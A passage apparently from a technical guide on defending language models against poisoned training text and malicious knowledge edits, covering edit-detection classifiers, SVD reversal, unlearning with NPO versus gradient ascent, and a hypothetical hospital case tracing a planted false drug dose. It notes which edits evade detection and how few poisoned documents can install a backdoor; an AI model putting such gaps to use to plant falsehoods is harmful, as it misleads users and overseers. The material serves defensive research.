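*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tests whether a classifier can recognise such edits. The researchers made 1,000 edits in each of 16 combinations of model, editing method and dataset, kept the successful ones, and trained a classifier on 126 facts, half of them edited. The classifier used the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that it flagged, ranged from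 98% for ROME to 54% for a method called MEND. ROME's edits were easier to detect partly because they left the model unusually confident in the new answer.

A classifier trained on edits to the original model also worked on edits to a fine-tuned version, so the operator doesn't need examples of the attacker's edits. The operator must still know the editing method and have a list of facts to check. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of knowledge editing, concludes that such requirements limit the practical benefit. The classifier also can't distinguish a malicious edit from a correction, and its developers left the study of changes made by fine-tuning for future work.

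The same research group later trained models to predict the planted answer from the edited matrix alone, without a list (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*). The models were right in 89% to nearly 100% of cases, and almost as often for kinds of fact not in their training.

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues use a singular value decomposition, as *Watch the Weights* does, but apply it to the edited matrix itself. They then leave out the k strongest parts:

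W_repaired = W_edited − (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

This works if the edit is concentrated in the strongest parts. The table gives the results for ROME with the best k for each model.

| Model | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

An answer counted as restored if its first token matched the original model's. The repair seems to do little general damage, since Llama 3 scored about the same on six language tasks before and after. However, both scores come from edited models, so a comparison with the unedited model would have been more informative.

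This method's main advantage is that it doesn't require the original weights. An operator who has them can simply put the old matrix back. There is little reason to expect the method to undo poisoned training, which usually makes small changes to many matrices instead of a large change to one.

### How well the repairs work

| Repair | What it needs | How well it restores the fact | What it damages |
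|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A checkpoint from before the false text | Completely | Everything learned since then |
| Retrain without the documents | That checkpoint and a list of the documents | Depends on how many of the documents the operator finds | Little, but it takes a lot of computing |
| Unlearn the documents | The documents and some ordinary text | 21% to 73% of lost answers in one experiment | 4% to 32% of the answers that were still right |
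| Train on true statements | The true answer to each damaged fact | Direct questions, but not always decisions that depend on the fact | Possibly other facts, as with any further training |
| Change activations at run time | Control of the running model | Unknown for facts | Possibly unrelated answers |

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is the only repair certain to work, because it brings back the exact weights. If the false text is spread through the whole update, the only clean checkpoint is the old model, so the operator loses the entire update. With LoRA, removing the added weights has the same effect.

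Retraining without the poisoned documents keeps the rest of the update, but a few missed documents could still corrupt the model. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the operator finds 700, the remaining 300 are still more than the 250 that were enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Nobody knows whether 300 would be enough to change a well-known fact in the model, so the operator should keep scoring that fact during retraining.

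Unlearning starts from the damaged model, and Rezaei and colleagues have the best measurements of how well it works. Their original model correctly answered 66% of 1,051 questions about 50 famous people. After training on 3,000 passages that repeated each false fact about 60 times among unrelated true ones, it answered 46% correctly. They tried three unlearning methods, none of which used the true answers. Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the false passages less likely, lowered accuracy further, to 35%. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) raised it from 46% to 63%.

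The difference probably comes from how hard each method pushes. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability in the damaged model. Gradient ascent pushes the log-probability down with constant force. In NPO, the force is proportional to

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the operator chooses. With β = 1, the force is 1 at the start and 0.18 once the token is a tenth as likely as before. NPO therefore eases off once the false text has become unlikely, while gradient ascent keeps changing the model.

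NPO recovered 73% of the answers that the false text had changed from right to wrong, compared with 21% for gradient ascent. It also spoiled only 4% of the answers that had stayed right, while gradient ascent spoiled 32%. Since NPO used no true statements about these people, the false text must have suppressed the original facts without erasing them. Recovery was best for the kinds of fact the original model knew well, such as citizenship, and poor for others, such as cause of death.

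This test was favourable because the researchers used LoRA for both the damage and the repair, so removing the added weights would have restored the model completely. In a messier experiment, they replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people. Accuracy on those five fell from 67% to 31%, and none of the methods raised it above 33%.

Training on true statements requires the operator to know which facts are wrong, so it can't repair any that the monitor missed. Decisions that depend on a fact may also stay wrong after this training, as they did in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment. Writing the true answer back with an editing method would probably be an even shallower repair. New training text should not copy the watch-list questions.

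Changing activations at run time leaves the falsehood in the weights, so the change has to stay in place as long as the model is in use. Nobody has shown that such changes, including Parekh's feature suppression, restore a true fact.

Patching in a clean hidden state can help diagnose the damage, but it doesn't repair the model. The clean state has to come from running the old model on the same prompt, so an operator who does that for every question could use the old model's answer instead.

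### An alarm on a drug dose

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is updating a model on a year of medical news, guidelines and forum posts. Its watch list gives the maximum daily dose of a blood-pressure drug as 40 mg and lists 80 mg as the rival value. Halfway through the update, the alarm goes off. Either the regulator has raised the maximum to 80 mg, or the model has learned the wrong dose from false text. The operator pauses training, asks a pharmacist to check the current label and runs the other checks.

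| Reading | Old model | Latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 40 mg | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Probability of 80 mg | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Preference margin | +2.6 | −1.7 |

Nearly all the probability that 40 mg lost has gone to 80 mg, so the update replaced the old dose rather than just erasing it. Nine out of ten new phrasings give the same result. The model's doses for similar drugs have changed no more than they do in clean updates. When the operator asks whether a patient taking 60 mg a day is over the limit, the model answers no. The model has clearly learned a new dose, but all these results are consistent with either poison or a correct update.

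The clean twin, trained on text from a few medical publishers, still gives 40 mg the higher probability. This makes a real change to the label less likely, because those publishers would probably have reported it. But the regulator may have changed the label after the twin's training cutoff.

A text search finds 340 passages that mention the drug close to "80 mg". The operator now knows what to look for:

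| Evidence | If the regulator raised the maximum | If the text is false |
|---|---|---|
| Current label | 80 mg, with a revision date | 40 mg |
| Where the passages come from | The regulator, journals and hospitals, as well as forums | Mostly comment sections and obscure websites |
| What they say about 40 mg | That it was the limit until the revision | Usually nothing |
| When they appeared | After the revision | At a time unrelated to any announcement |

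Of the 340 passages, 310 are comments posted within the same two weeks, and most cite a clinical trial that no registry lists. The next morning, the pharmacist confirms that the maximum is still 40 mg. The label alone proves the model's new answer is wrong. The comments suggest that somebody planted the false limit, although people copying one mistaken post could have produced a similar pattern. The other 30 passages correctly describe 80 mg as the limit for a different condition, so they stay in the data.

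The operator returns to the last checkpoint before the first false comment, removes the 310 comments and resumes training. When the run reaches the step where the alarm went off, the margin is +2.4, close to the twin's +2.5. This is good evidence that the comments caused the change. If the margin had fallen again, it would probably have meant that the search had missed some of the false text.

The operator then reads everything else the same accounts posted, because whoever runs them may have planted other false doses, including some for drugs that aren't on the watch list.

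If the pharmacist had instead found a revised label giving 80 mg, the operator would have corrected the watch list and let the update continue. The old model would then have been the urgent problem, because it was still giving staff an outdated limit.
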